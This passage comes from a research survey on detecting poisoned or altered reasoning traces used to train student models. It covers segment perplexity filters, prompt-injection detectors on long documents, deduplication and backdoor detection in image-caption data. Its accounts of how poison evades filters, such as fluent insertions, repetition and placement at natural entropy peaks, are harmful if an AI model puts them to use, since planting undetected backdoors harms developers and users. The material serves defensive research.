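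The developer therefore needs a reference set of traces from another source, preferably answering the same questions. A small set would be enough to detect crude alterations. At the rates Hartman and colleagues measured, about 18 of 30 traces from antidistillation sampling would be degenerate, while a sample of 30 unaltered traces would probably include none. TraceGuard might be detectable from an unusually low count of words like "Wait".

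A smaller difference is harder to interpret. Converted to loss per token, TraceGuard's shift is roughly 0.11 nats with up to ten deletions and 0.31 with up to 50. The average losses of the 11 teachers that Yang and colleagues compared differed by up to 0.8 nats, although a different model computed them. If traces from two teachers differ by 0.3 nats, one teacher's owner may have altered its traces, or one model may write more tersely. The reference set could also be altered, and if both datasets come from the same affected teacher, comparing them may show no difference.

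The best reference would be the same teacher without the alteration. A developer might have older traces from the same model version or be able to run an openly released copy. Neither is certain to help, because the owner of a closed model can alter everything it publishes, and Li and colleagues point out that DOGe's changes remain in any weights the owner releases.

Even if the developer found a convincing difference between the datasets, they wouldn't know which samples to delete, since the signal may be spread thinly across all of them. They could reject the whole dataset or rewrite it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. For reasoning traces, paraphrasing might also introduce errors or pass on traits of the paraphrasing model.

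Another option is to train one student on each dataset and compare the students. This would reveal antidistillation if the gap in accuracy were large enough. To find a subliminal trait, the developer has to ask the right question under the right conditions. The Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt (the standing instruction before each conversation) as in training, but in only 12.9% without that prompt.

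A trait can also change a student without appearing in its answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained students on numbers generated by teachers that loved, thought about or hated owls. Students of the owl-hating teacher named the owl as their favourite in 0% of answers, but their internal representations of unrelated images moved towards owls about as much as the other students' did.

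## Experiments on scoring long text in segments

Scoring a long trace in segments avoids most of the dilution. A program computes an outlier score for each segment (a segment score) and judges the whole trace by its most extreme segment. A 50-token insertion then makes up a quarter of a 200-token segment instead of 1% of a 5,000-token trace. But a clean trace also gets many more chances to look unusual.

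### Two rules and a worked example

Let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the average loss per token in each of a trace's n segments. The maximum rule gives the trace the score

max ℓᵢ,

and the jump rule uses the largest difference between neighbouring segments,

max |ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ|.

The insertion in the earlier calculation had 50 tokens with 3 extra nats each, which raised the average loss of a 5,000-token trace by only 0.03 nats. If we cut the trace into 25 segments of 200 tokens and the insertion falls inside one of them, that segment's average loss rises by 0.75 nats and its perplexity is 2.1 times as high. The average loss also rises by about 0.75 nats from the previous segment to this one, then falls by about the same amount in the next.

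An insertion at a random position crosses a boundary about 24% of the time. At worst, the boundary splits it in half and each segment's score rises by 0.375 nats. If the segments overlap, with a new 200-token segment starting every 100 tokens, any 50-token passage lies entirely inside at least one of them, but there are almost twice as many segments to score.

The jump rule has an advantage when a dataset mixes traces from different teachers. Yang and colleagues compared teachers whose average losses differed by up to 0.8 nats, which is more than the insertion adds to its segment. The maximum rule could therefore rank ordinary segments from a terse teacher above a poisoned segment from another teacher. The jump rule compares segments of the same trace, so the difference between teachers cancels out, but the comparison also adds noise. If token losses vary independently with a standard deviation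 of 2 nats, the insertion shifts its segment by 5.3 standard deviations under the maximum rule and by 3.75 under the jump rule.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose the threshold flags 1% of clean segments. The probability that a clean trace with 25 independent segments has at least one above the threshold is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. The filter would delete about 220 of 1,000 such traces. A 20,000-token trace has 100 segments, and the probability rises to 63%. To keep the false positive rate per trace at 1%, the developer can flag only 0.04% of clean segments in the shorter traces and 0.01% in the longer ones.

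In an ideal case, a stricter threshold has little downside. The table applies when token losses are independent, segment averages are normally distributed, the insertion doesn't cross a segment boundary, and the maximum-rule threshold deletes 1% of clean 5,000-token traces.

| Segment length | Segments per trace | Shift in standard deviations | Poisoned traces caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 4.7 | over 99% |
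| 50 | 100 | 10.6 | over 99% |
| 200 | 25 | 5.3 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.4 | 31% |
| 5,000 (whole trace) | 1 | 1.1 | 10% |

The shift is largest when the segment is as long as the insertion, but the developer doesn't know that length. The table also depends on all 50 tokens being surprising. If the passage is fluent and only its first five tokens have the extra 3 nats, a 200-token segment shifts by half a standard deviation. The filter then catches about 1% of the poisoned traces and deletes the same share of the clean ones.

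Segments in a real trace are not independent, because they share an author, a subject and a style. This lowers the FPR per trace below 22%, since the false alarms are concentrated in fewer traces, but it also makes the deletions more uneven. Suppose 1% of all clean segments are above the threshold, and all of them come from chemistry traces, which make up 5% of the dataset. Then one in five chemistry segments is above the threshold. If these segments are spread at random among the chemistry traces, the filter deletes nearly every chemistry trace, or about 5% of the dataset.

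A developer can set the threshold without knowing how the segments depend on each other by taking the highest segment score from each trace in a set presumed clean and using the 99th percentile of those maxima. About 1% of similar clean traces will exceed this threshold. Longer traces tend to have higher maxima, so a single threshold would delete mostly long traces. Separate thresholds for different lengths would correct this but need more data. With 1,000 reference traces, the 99th percentile depends on the ten highest maxima. If the traces are divided by length into five groups of 200, each group's threshold depends on only its two highest maxima.

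### Tests on emails and retrieved passages

The published tests of segment scores used emails, database passages and other documents that a model reads at inference time. None used reasoning traces or training data, so the results apply to poisoned reasoning traces only by analogy.

Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter for emails with planted instructions to reveal a user's passport number. The filter flags an email if the perplexity of any window of tokens exceeds a threshold set on harmless emails. Windows of 20 tokens worked best, catching 81% of attacks with no false positives and 90.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. These attacks evidently came from an optimisation method that leaves strings of nonsense in the email. Perplexity filtering caught no attacks from two methods that write readable instructions, at the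 same 1% rate. The report also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic.

*SCI-Defense* (2026), which protects systems that rank products or web pages, uses even shorter windows. It computes GPT-2 perplexity in 10-token windows and flags a text based on its worst window. It reads only the first 1,024 tokens, which would be about a fifth of a 5,000-token trace. Covering the whole trace would take 500 windows. If the windows were independent, a 1% false alarm rate per window would then flag 99% of clean traces.

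Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, used both rules in their simplest form. They studied systems that look up passages in a database before answering a question, where an attacker has planted false passages. Their filter, RAGuard, cuts each passage into two chunks and computes the average loss of each under GPT-2. It flags the passage if the difference between the two losses is below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile, or if the larger loss is above the 97.5th percentile. RAGuard calculates these percentiles from 1,000 passages sampled from the database.

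The table gives the TPR and FPR against the strongest attack in the study, on three collections of questions and passages.

| Collection | Whole-text perplexity | Perplexity in windows | Two-chunk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59%, 70% | 71%, 20% | 89%, 4% |
| MS-MARCO | 58%, 40% | 72%, 20% | 65%, 3% |
| HotpotQA | 41%, 70% | 73%, 19% | 71%, 5% |

The two-chunk rules gave far fewer false positives than either alternative. The full filter did better still, with a true positive rate of 92% to 96%, but it also removes passages that are suspiciously similar to the user's question. That check can't be applied to a dataset of traces, which has no user's question to compare them with. Cheng and colleagues also report that the full filter caught 92% to 96% of poisoned passages written by GPT-4, but this doesn't show that the chunk rules alone detect fluent poisoned text.

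The exact percentages need some caution. A reduced version of the filter, which uses only the difference and the similarity check, flagged 40% of clean passages in Natural Questions. The full filter flags everything the reduced version flags and more, so its FPR should be at least 40% if the thresholds were the same, but the reported figure is 2.8%.

Cheng and colleagues found that two chunks were enough, but they tested on database passages, which are short. When a 5,000-token trace is split in two, a 50-token insertion raises the average of the 2,500-token half that contains it by 0.06 nats. That is 1.1 standard deviations of the difference between the halves, which is no better than scoring the whole trace. A long trace therefore needs more chunks, and scoring more chunks produces more false alarms.

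Repetition can also defeat a perplexity filter. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that repeating a malicious text was enough to bring its perplexity below that of clean documents. The later copies are easy to predict and pull down the average. The first copy is still as hard to predict, so a maximum rule with short segments might catch it, though they don't report testing this. Flagging unusually low segment scores would be less useful on reasoning traces, because models often restate the problem and repeat their calculations.

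### Detectors on long documents

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors of prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a document to mislead the model that reads it. The documents ran from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, and the hidden instruction claimed to come from someone in authority. In a scientific paper, for example, a paragraph supposedly from the conference chairs told the model to give a high rating. As in the textbook attack, a fluent passage makes up a small part of a long text.

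There were 100 synthetic documents for each task. The table gives the TPR and FPR of five detectors.

| Detector | Papers | CVs | Emails | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 66%, 0% | 55%, 0% | 15%, 0% | 87%, 0% |
| Prompt Guard | 38%, 4% | 58%, 0% | 2%, 1% | 63%, 0% |
| Attention Tracker | 97%, 43% | 100%, 35% | 79%, 43% | 81%, 23% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 100%, 75% | 100%, 41% | 100%, 95% | 95%, 73% |
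| DataSentinel | 100%, 100% | 100%, 99% | 86%, 77% | 100%, 54% |

The other four detectors flagged either every document or none. Earlier benchmarks mostly used inputs of tens to a few hundred tokens, and Liu, Jia and colleagues conclude that detectors that seemed effective on those inputs don't work well on long documents. PIShield is a partial exception, since it caught more than half of the attacks in three of the four tasks without a false positive.

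The benchmark doesn't run the same detectors on shortened versions of the documents, so this table alone can't show that length caused the failures. A separate test varied the length while keeping the attack fixed, using defences that try to stop the attack. Against PromptLocate, a defence that looks for the planted passage and removes it, the attack succeeded 13% of the time when the document was only the paper's abstract and 45% of the time when it was the full paper.

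Liu, Jia and colleagues then cut each document into segments of equal length, ran the detector on each segment, and flagged the document if any segment was flagged. Shorter segments let fewer attacks through but greatly increased false positives, while longer segments did the reverse. No detector reached a good balance at any segment length. This is unsurprising, since a detector that flags 4% of clean segments would flag 64% of clean documents if each document had 25 independent segments.

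These detectors are mostly trained classifiers or language models that judge the text, and none is a perplexity filter. But testing many segments has the same drawback with any score, as it did when RFTC split responses into sentences.

### Natural peaks in reasoning traces

Reasoning traces probably contain more abrupt changes than emails or scientific papers. A model may abandon an approach, return to an earlier step, switch languages or write a burst of notation. If a clean chemistry trace contains 50 tokens of molecule strings, each with 3 extra nats of loss, they raise its segment score as much as the planted passage would. Short windows are especially vulnerable to these bursts. The nine clean tokens from GPT-OSS-20B quoted earlier averaged 5.7 nats each, more than the inserted tokens in the worked example would average in a typical trace.

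Researchers who study clean traces have mostly measured entropy instead of loss. If a model gives each possible next token v the probability p(v), the entropy at that position is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

Entropy is the expected loss on the next token under the model's own probabilities. When a model samples a trace from those probabilities, its average loss equals its average entropy, so loss should peak in roughly the same places as entropy. If a different model scores the trace, the peaks may be elsewhere.

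Entropy is very unevenly distributed across tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), 80% of a million sampled tokens had an entropy below 0.672. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total, while those with the highest were mainly transition words. It suggests using average entropy as a rough measure of how densely transition words occur. A segment may therefore have a high average just because the model changed course several times.

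*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) marked a token as high-entropy if its entropy was in the top 5% for its trace, then kept only stretches where most tokens in a five-token window were high-entropy. These stretches contained mostly transition words, not technical terms.

An entropy peak doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning changed direction. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens serve to plan the solution, and many reflect only a choice of wording. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) gives an example in which the next sentence could begin in several ways but its content is almost fixed. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus across studies on what these peaks represent.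 For a filter, it matters more that these peaks are common in clean traces.

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, measured something closer to a segment score. They split each trace into steps at blank lines, averaged the entropy within each step and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1 within the trace. They counted a change between neighbouring steps as a spike or a fall if it was more than two or three standard deviations from that trace's average change. If the changes were independent and normally distributed, a clean trace with 100 of them would have a 24% chance of containing at least one spike or fall, even at the limit of three standard deviations.

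On problems from the 2025 AIME, entropy in correct solutions fluctuated at first, settled, and then fell towards zero. In incorrect solutions it stayed noisy, with occasional sharp spikes. *Revisiting the UID Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) similarly describes erratic changes and sudden drops in incorrect traces. These curves are averages over many traces, and Gwak and colleagues note that individual traces of both kinds vary widely.

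A jump rule might therefore find mistakes more easily than poison. Gwak and colleagues sampled five traces per problem from a small DeepSeek model and compared the trace with the fewest jumps to the one with the most. The smoothest traces were correct 53% of the time and the most uneven ones 27%. For Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, the gap was much smaller (69% versus 63%). In clean-label poisoning the final answer is correct, so a poisoned trace may look smoother than a clean trace that ends in a wrong answer.

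### Thresholds for reasoning traces

The decline over a correct trace suggests that thresholds should vary with position. A segment score that is ordinary in the first tenth of a trace could be very unusual in the last tenth. A developer could compare each segment with segments at the same relative position in other traces, which should make a passage planted near the end easier to detect. This would help less near the beginning, where *OPERA* found many of its perplexity peaks. It may also help less near the end of the longest traces, where perplexity in that study became more variable again.

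A developer could also leave transition words out of the score by averaging the loss over content tokens only. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* separates the probability a model gives to connecting words and formatting from the probability it gives to content. With a content-only score, an ordinary "wait" would not raise the score, but an unexpected mention of medical privacy would. Molecule strings would still raise it. No one seems to have tried this on poisoned traces.

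To set a threshold, a developer needs to know how much the highest segment score varies between clean traces of similar length and subject. The entropy measurements don't show this because they describe averages and common words. Computing it for s1K would require scoring only 1,000 traces.

Segment scores may be more useful for choosing what to inspect than for deleting traces automatically. With 1,000 traces of 25 segments and a threshold that flags 1% of clean segments, a language-model judge would read about 250 clean segments, or 50,000 tokens, instead of 5 million. The judge could also use the surrounding text to help tell a planted change of subject from a normal change of approach. But it would read only flagged segments, so it would miss most fluent insertions. An attacker can also place the change of subject where clean traces have their own score peaks, and the appended VPN trace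 in the altered s1K data already begins with "Wait".

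## Surveys of real datasets: duplicates and natural outliers

A filter that flags unusual traces also flags some that no attacker planted. Developers already search their datasets for some of these, mostly duplicates, and their reports show how common such samples are and which ones the usual checks miss.

### Duplicates in pretraining text

The practice of removing duplicates comes from pretraining on web text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues searched four public datasets for duplicates. They used MinHash to find whole samples that were nearly identical, then confirmed each match by edit distance. They also ran an exact search for any 50-token passage that occurred more than once.

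| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Samples that are near-duplicates | Tokens in a repeated passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 486 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 793 | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| Wiki-40B (encyclopedia pages) | 768 | 0.39% | 2.76% |
| LM1B (single sentences) | 32 | 4.86% | 0.76% |

The exact search found more repeated text in the three datasets with longer documents. In LM1B, 90% of the samples have fewer than 50 tokens, so they are too short to contain a match. Reasoning traces are longer still, which favours exact search, consistent with the earlier calculation.

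C4's creators had removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word sentence still occurred 61,036 times in the training data, presumably because the text around it varied. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 250 documents, so ordinary cleaning can leave far more copies of a shared sentence than an attack requires.

Most of these duplicates appear benign. Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 and Wiki-40B was computer-generated, with only the names, places or dates changed. One group of near-duplicates in C4 contained 250,933 pages. A clustering filter that treats every tight group as suspect would flag these templated pages along with any poisoned samples.

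### What reasoning pipelines compare

Builders of reasoning datasets use similar tools, but mostly on the questions. Guha, Marten and colleagues (*OpenThoughts*, 2025) built OpenThoughts3, a dataset of 1.2 million samples. They removed exact duplicates from the mathematics and science questions but did not deduplicate the programming questions. A teacher model then answered each question 16 times, and they kept all the answers because no answer filter they tried produced a clearly better student model.

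Similarity thresholds for duplicates differ widely between projects. *NaturalReasoning* (2025), a collection of 2.8 million questions, treats two questions as duplicates at a MinHash similarity of 0.55. *SAND-Math* (2025) compares embeddings instead, and a threshold of 0.99 removed 1,293 items, or 7.3%. *m1* (2025), a medical reasoning project, follows the OpenThoughts procedure, so any gap in that procedure also affects *m1*.

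A check for duplicate questions misses an altered trace if its question is unique. The textbook attack left the questions in s1K unchanged, and each of the 1,000 questions occurs only once, so the check removes nothing.

Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, report how much each check removed. They started with finance questions from Glaive, a public collection of 20 million reasoning samples. They removed questions with similar embeddings and used classifiers to select self-contained finance questions, which left 111,655 samples. The remaining steps were:

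| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match between questions, after normalising the text | 12 | 111,643 |
| Unusually long shared beginnings among questions | 18,073 | 93,570 |
| Text not in English, or containing Chinese characters | 143 | 93,427 |
| Reasoning traces under 1,000 tokens | 48,775 | 44,652 |

Exact matching found almost no duplicates, while the check for shared beginnings removed 16% of the samples. Questions with the same beginning often differ only in a few names or numbers, like the template pages in C4. Thousands of these templated questions had passed both the exact match and an earlier embedding check.

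Some tools also compare the output. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, hashes the question and output of each reasoning sample together. Changing a single character changes the hash, so an exact check would keep both the altered trace and the original. The toolkit's near-duplicate option, with a default threshold of 0.85, could still match them.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a threshold of 0.95 for the Jaccard similarity between training samples. If the comparison includes the trace, inserting m tokens into a trace of T tokens gives a similarity of about T/(T + m), so a 5,000-token trace still matches its original after an insertion of up to about 260 tokens. A trace with a short advertisement inserted would therefore match its clean original, but one with a 2,000-token trace appended would not. The pipeline excludes incoming samples that duplicate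 registered ones, so if the poisoned copy arrived first, the pipeline would reject the clean one.

### Checking for benchmark questions

Developers also decontaminate their data by removing questions that overlap with their test benchmarks. *s1* (2025), which introduced the s1K dataset, excluded questions that shared more than an eight-token sequence with any of three benchmarks. In *NaturalReasoning*, a similar check for 13-token sequences removed 0.026% of the items. *SAND-Math* used a language model to compare each of its questions with the five nearest benchmark questions, and removed four of its own.

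Guha and colleagues tested their version, which discards a sample if it shares a 13-token sequence with a benchmark question or if the two texts are at least 75% similar by an edit-based measure. The test used 3,092 benchmark questions, some copied exactly and others reworded, reformatted or placed inside longer text, along with 3,000 original questions. The rule missed 12 of the contaminated questions and discarded 1.4% of the clean ones.

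That is a TPR of 99.6%, higher than most poison filters achieve. However, Guha and colleagues tuned the rule on this kind of test data and had a list of benchmark questions to look for, which a developer who suspects poison would not have. Applying the same 13-token rule between traces would probably flag a large share of clean data, because one teacher repeats many stock phrases and standard calculations.

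### When poison forms duplicates

Poisoned traces are near-duplicates only if they share most of their text, as with the long fixed preamble in *BadThink*. If otherwise different traces share a fixed sentence or book title, only that passage repeats, and an attacker can avoid even this repetition by rewriting the passage for each trace.

Embeddings can find some rewritten text. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a project on checking factual claims, notes that MinHash at a threshold of 0.7 misses paraphrased claims, and it adds an embedding comparison to find them. This works because a paraphrased claim has the same overall meaning as the original, whereas two poisoned traces on different problems may share only a few sentences.

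Clean traces can also resemble each other. When a teacher answers the same question 16 times, the traces repeat the same facts, equations and often the same method. OpenThoughts3 has 1.2 million samples, or about 75,000 such groups. A filter that deletes dense clusters could remove many of these groups, and one that deletes near-duplicate traces would remove the variety that the repeated answers were meant to provide.

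These groups could help a developer find poison, though no one seems to have published a test of this. Each trace shares its question with 15 others, so comparing them removes the effect of subject. If an attacker altered 1% of the traces at random, 86% of the altered traces would be in groups where the other 15 were all clean. A textbook recommendation that appears in only one of 16 answers should be easier to notice. An attacker could respond by altering all 16 traces for fewer questions.

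A low duplicate rate does not rule out a small group of poisoned traces. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) sampled pairs of passages from its collections of reasoning traces and found no pair with a cosine similarity above 0.9. But if 250 of 114,000 passages were nearly identical, only about one random pair in 200,000 would contain two of them. To find them, a developer would have to search for each passage's nearest neighbours.

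### Isolated poison in image and caption data

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used nearest neighbours to find poisoned image-caption pairs in training data for CLIP. CLIP is a type of model that learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The attacker adds a small patch to some images and changes their captions to mention a banana. Poisoning 0.01% of the data was enough for the patch to make the trained model identify nearly any image as a banana.

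Their filter works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Compute a vector for each image.
3. Draw a random batch of, for example, 1,024 images.
4. Measure each image's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch, with k = 16 in their illustration.
5. Give a high outlier score to images with distant neighbours. A refined version divides an image's distance by the same distance for each of its neighbours and averages the ratios, so that it compares local densities.

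The density score was tested on the part of CC3M, a public dataset of images and captions, that was still online, about 2.3 million pairs. With ResNet-50, an image network, it ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one more than 99.8% of the time for the patch attack. Scoring took 15 minutes on four graphics processors, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two earlier methods. That excludes training the model, which took roughly 100 processor-hours for each attack.

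Huang and colleagues then computed a related density score for each pair, deleted the highest-scoring 10% of pairs from each poisoned dataset, and retrained. The attack success rate fell below 1% in seven of nine attacks, and to 9.6% and 15% in the other two.

The results were less consistent with another image network, ViT-B-16. In the clean-label version of the attack, the attacker adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention the target. For this version, the density score ranked a poisoned image above a clean one 97% of the time with ResNet-50 but only 71% with ViT-B-16. The attack succeeded only 19% of the time on ViT-B-16, so the model may not have learned the patch well enough to separate the poisoned images from clean ones.

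### The birthday cake in CC3M

The same method also found outliers in CC3M that the researchers had not planted. They inspected the original images with the highest outlier scores, and many were placeholders for images that were no longer available. Others showed similar birthday cakes with number-shaped candles and shared a caption that occurred 798 times, or in about 0.03% of the data.

Huang and colleagues suspected that these images acted as an accidental backdoor. They used optimisation to recover a trigger pattern for the caption from their own model and from a public model trained on CC12M, a larger dataset. When they added the patterns to unrelated test images, their own model matched the images to the birthday-cake caption 92% of the time, and the public model did so 99% of the time.

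The repeated images could plausibly have caused the effect, since 798 images with one caption resemble what an attacker would plant. But these success rates alone do not prove it, because an optimised pattern can sometimes also mislead a model trained on ordinary data. Counting identical captions would also have found these images, although ordinary captions may repeat too.

### Isolated and clustered poison

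In RFTC's text experiments, poisoned responses containing the same malicious sentence formed tight clusters, while clean responses were scattered. Huang and colleagues seem to report the opposite for images, where poisoned samples have distant neighbours. Both results can hold because the two studies measure density at different scales.

The poisoned images also lie close to one another in the whole dataset, but a batch rarely contains more than one of them. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 contains 0.1 poisoned images on average. When a poisoned image does appear, its nearest neighbours in the batch are almost certainly clean and therefore far away.

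Suppose 100 of 10,000 text responses share a malicious sentence and lie close together. In the whole dataset, the 16 nearest neighbours of each poisoned response are also poisoned, so the response lies in a dense region. A random batch of 1,024 contains only about ten poisoned responses, so the 16th nearest neighbour of each one must be clean, and the same response looks isolated. With k = 16, all the nearest neighbours of a poisoned response can be poisoned only if the batch contains at least 17 poisoned samples, or about 1.7% of the batch.

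The distances Huang and colleagues measured fit this explanation. As they raised the poison rate within a batch, the distances for poisoned images fell sharply while those for clean images stayed about the same. They report that their detectors still worked at poison rates of up to 10%, so the method does not seem to need a very low rate.

Either pattern appears only if the poison changes the vectors enough. CLIP training strengthens the representation of a patch that always appears with the same caption, but a merged textbook recommendation probably has no comparable effect on a whole trace.

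Small batches also make rare subjects look isolated. According to Guha and colleagues, OpenThoughts-114K has about 89,000 mathematics questions, 20,000 programming questions, 4,000 science questions and 1,000 puzzles. A batch of 1,024 would contain about nine puzzles, so even if they all lay close together, the 16th nearest neighbour of each would be a trace on another subject. A larger batch would fix this for puzzles, but it would also let more poisoned samples appear together.

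### Natural outliers in clean traces

Most of the traces a filter deletes could come from rare subjects. Science and puzzles together make up 4.4% of OpenThoughts-114K, so a filter that removes the 5% of traces farthest from the centre of the dataset could delete nearly all the science and puzzle traces before it removed any altered mathematics traces.

Looping traces are another common kind of outlier. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small language models, describes filtering reasoning traces for excessive repetition, poor formatting and unwanted changes of language. Small models seem especially likely to produce loops. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, says that long training on extended tasks makes small models prone to them, and describes a training stage added to correct this.

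Hartman and colleagues found that 1.0% of unaltered traces were repetitive. At that rate, a dataset of 114,000 traces would contain about 1,140 repetitive ones, so a developer who finds a few loops cannot tell from them whether the teacher's owner altered the traces.

Some traces also end abruptly. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) explains that training often truncates traces at a fixed limit, typically 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. A filter that scores the last token or segment may treat truncated traces as outliers because they stop in the middle of an argument. Truncation can also remove poison, such as a second trace that an attacker appends to one already at the limit. A developer should therefore filter traces after truncation, so that the filter scores the same text the model trains on.

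Language changes seem to be rare in some collections. Hayrapetyan and colleagues removed 143 of 93,570 samples (0.15%) with language checks, but their data came from English-language finance questions. The same checks would delete much legitimate reasoning from a multilingual dataset.

Developers can find many of these outliers with simple rules for repetition, missing endings and language. Applying these rules before a statistical filter would keep the obvious cases from using up the filter's limited number of deletions. Traces on rare subjects would remain among the outliers, because no such rule separates an unusual but valuable chemistry trace from a poisoned one.

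### Confirmed incidents

None of the work cited in this section reports a confirmed case of someone poisoning a public reasoning dataset outside an experiment. Chaudhari and colleagues altered public data, but only to test an attack. Poisoned datasets could still exist undetected, since developers whose models do well on benchmarks may have no reason to look for them.

Poisoned samples could also spread when other datasets reuse them. OpenThoughts2-1M, the predecessor of OpenThoughts3, included 600,000 samples from OpenR1-Math, whose answers had passed verification. Checking answers would not have removed clean-label poison if there had been any. Accidental patterns can also stay in public data for years. Huang and colleagues described the birthday-cake images in CC3M in 2025, seven years after the dataset came out.

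## Experiments on what filtering removes from reasoning data

When poisoned traces are rare, most of the traces a filter deletes are clean. How much this hurts the developer depends on how many clean traces the filter deletes and whether they would have improved the student model more than the traces it keeps.

### Counting the deleted traces

The perplexity threshold that Chaudhari and colleagues tried flagged 15% of poisoned traces and 18% of clean ones. Applied to 1,000 traces, 10 of them poisoned, it would delete on average 1.5 poisoned traces and 178 clean ones. About 820 traces would remain, 8.5 of them poisoned, so the poison rate would rise slightly, from 1% to 1.04%.

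A filter with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% would be far better than anything yet shown to work on altered reasoning traces. On 100,000 traces with 250 poisoned, it deletes 225 poisoned traces and about 998 clean ones, and 25 poisoned traces remain. In general, the number of clean traces deleted for each poisoned one is

FPR × (1 − ε) / (TPR × ε),

which grows quickly as ε falls.

| Traces | Poisoned | TPR, FPR | Poisoned deleted | Clean deleted | Poisoned left |
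|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 15%, 18% | 1.5 | 178 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 90%, 1% | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 250 | 90%, 1% | 225 | 998 | 25 |
| 5.7 million | 250 | 90%, 1% | 225 | 57,000 | 25 |

The student still trains on the 25 poisoned traces that remain, and it is unclear whether that is few enough to stop it learning the planted behaviour. The textbook attack worked with ten altered traces, but in a dataset of only 1,000, while the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments of Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90. If an attack depends on the poison rate instead, as Draganov and colleagues found for theirs, the fall from 0.25% to 0.025% matters more than the count.

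The number of poisoned traces that survive also varies around the average of 25. If the filter catches each trace independently, usually between 16 and 34 will remain. But traces with the same planted phrase tend to get similar scores. If an attacker uses ten phrases in 25 traces each and the filter misses every trace with one of those phrases but catches the rest, the 25 survivors all reinforce each other.

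A developer can raise the TPR by lowering the threshold, but this may delete nearly everything. *Two-in-One* (2023) describes an attack that hides a second task in the training data of a text-generation model. To detect the attack, the paper used ONION to score each sentence by the average suspicion score of its words, and deleted whole samples. On translation data, a threshold that removed 97.1% of the malicious samples also removed about 95% of the clean ones. At those rates, our dataset of 1,000 traces would shrink to about 50. Results for summarisation followed a similar trend.

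Even a strict threshold can remove mostly clean samples. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* reports that only three of the 100 sentences with the highest perplexity were poisoned, so deleting all 100 would remove 97 clean sentences.

### Accuracy after deleting samples

The best measurements of the harm these deletions do come from short question-answering data. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four poisoned datasets, with and without a defence. The table shows their results averaged over the four kinds of trigger, along with the model's accuracy before any fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues measured on the same datasets.

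| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | No defence | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 29.3% | 41.4% | 38.2% | 39.7% | 40.8% | 25.1% |
| FreebaseQA | 54.8% | 62.7% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 62.6% | 52.7% |
| CoQA | 64.7% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 74.2% | 74.0% | 61.1% |
| NQ | 59.6% | 74.7% | 73.5% | 74.9% | 74.8% | 57.8% |

CUBE, GraCeFul and GradSentry delete training samples, while ONION removes words from the questions, so its losses have a different cause.

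CUBE deleted between 9% and 48% of the clean samples in these tests but lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points on average, which suggests that much of the data was redundant. A model that has seen 3,000 short trivia questions may learn little more about the format from another 1,500, and most of the facts it needs come from pretraining.

Wu and colleagues measured a nine-point loss after CUBE, while Zhao and colleagues found a loss of only 0.6 points in the same test, WebQA with the odd-word trigger. CUBE deleted about a fifth of the clean samples both times. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues updated the model's output layer as well as the LoRA matrices, and their model learned more from the unfiltered data. Filtering removed about half of that model's gain over its score of 29.3% before fine-tuning. Deleting the same share of clean samples can therefore reduce performance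 a little or a lot, depending on how much the model would have learned from the data.

Training on reasoning traces can raise a model's scores substantially, as it did with s1K, so filtering them could lower scores more than filtering a dataset that mostly teaches the format of an answer.

GradSentry's average stayed within 0.7 points of the undefended model on all four datasets. On clean data, where every deletion is a mistake, it deleted an average of 2.8% of the samples, mostly from WebQA. CUBE deleted 9% of the clean NQ samples, 21% of WebQA, 34% of FreebaseQA and 43% of CoQA. If most datasets that developers download are clean, they will usually lose these samples without gaining any security.

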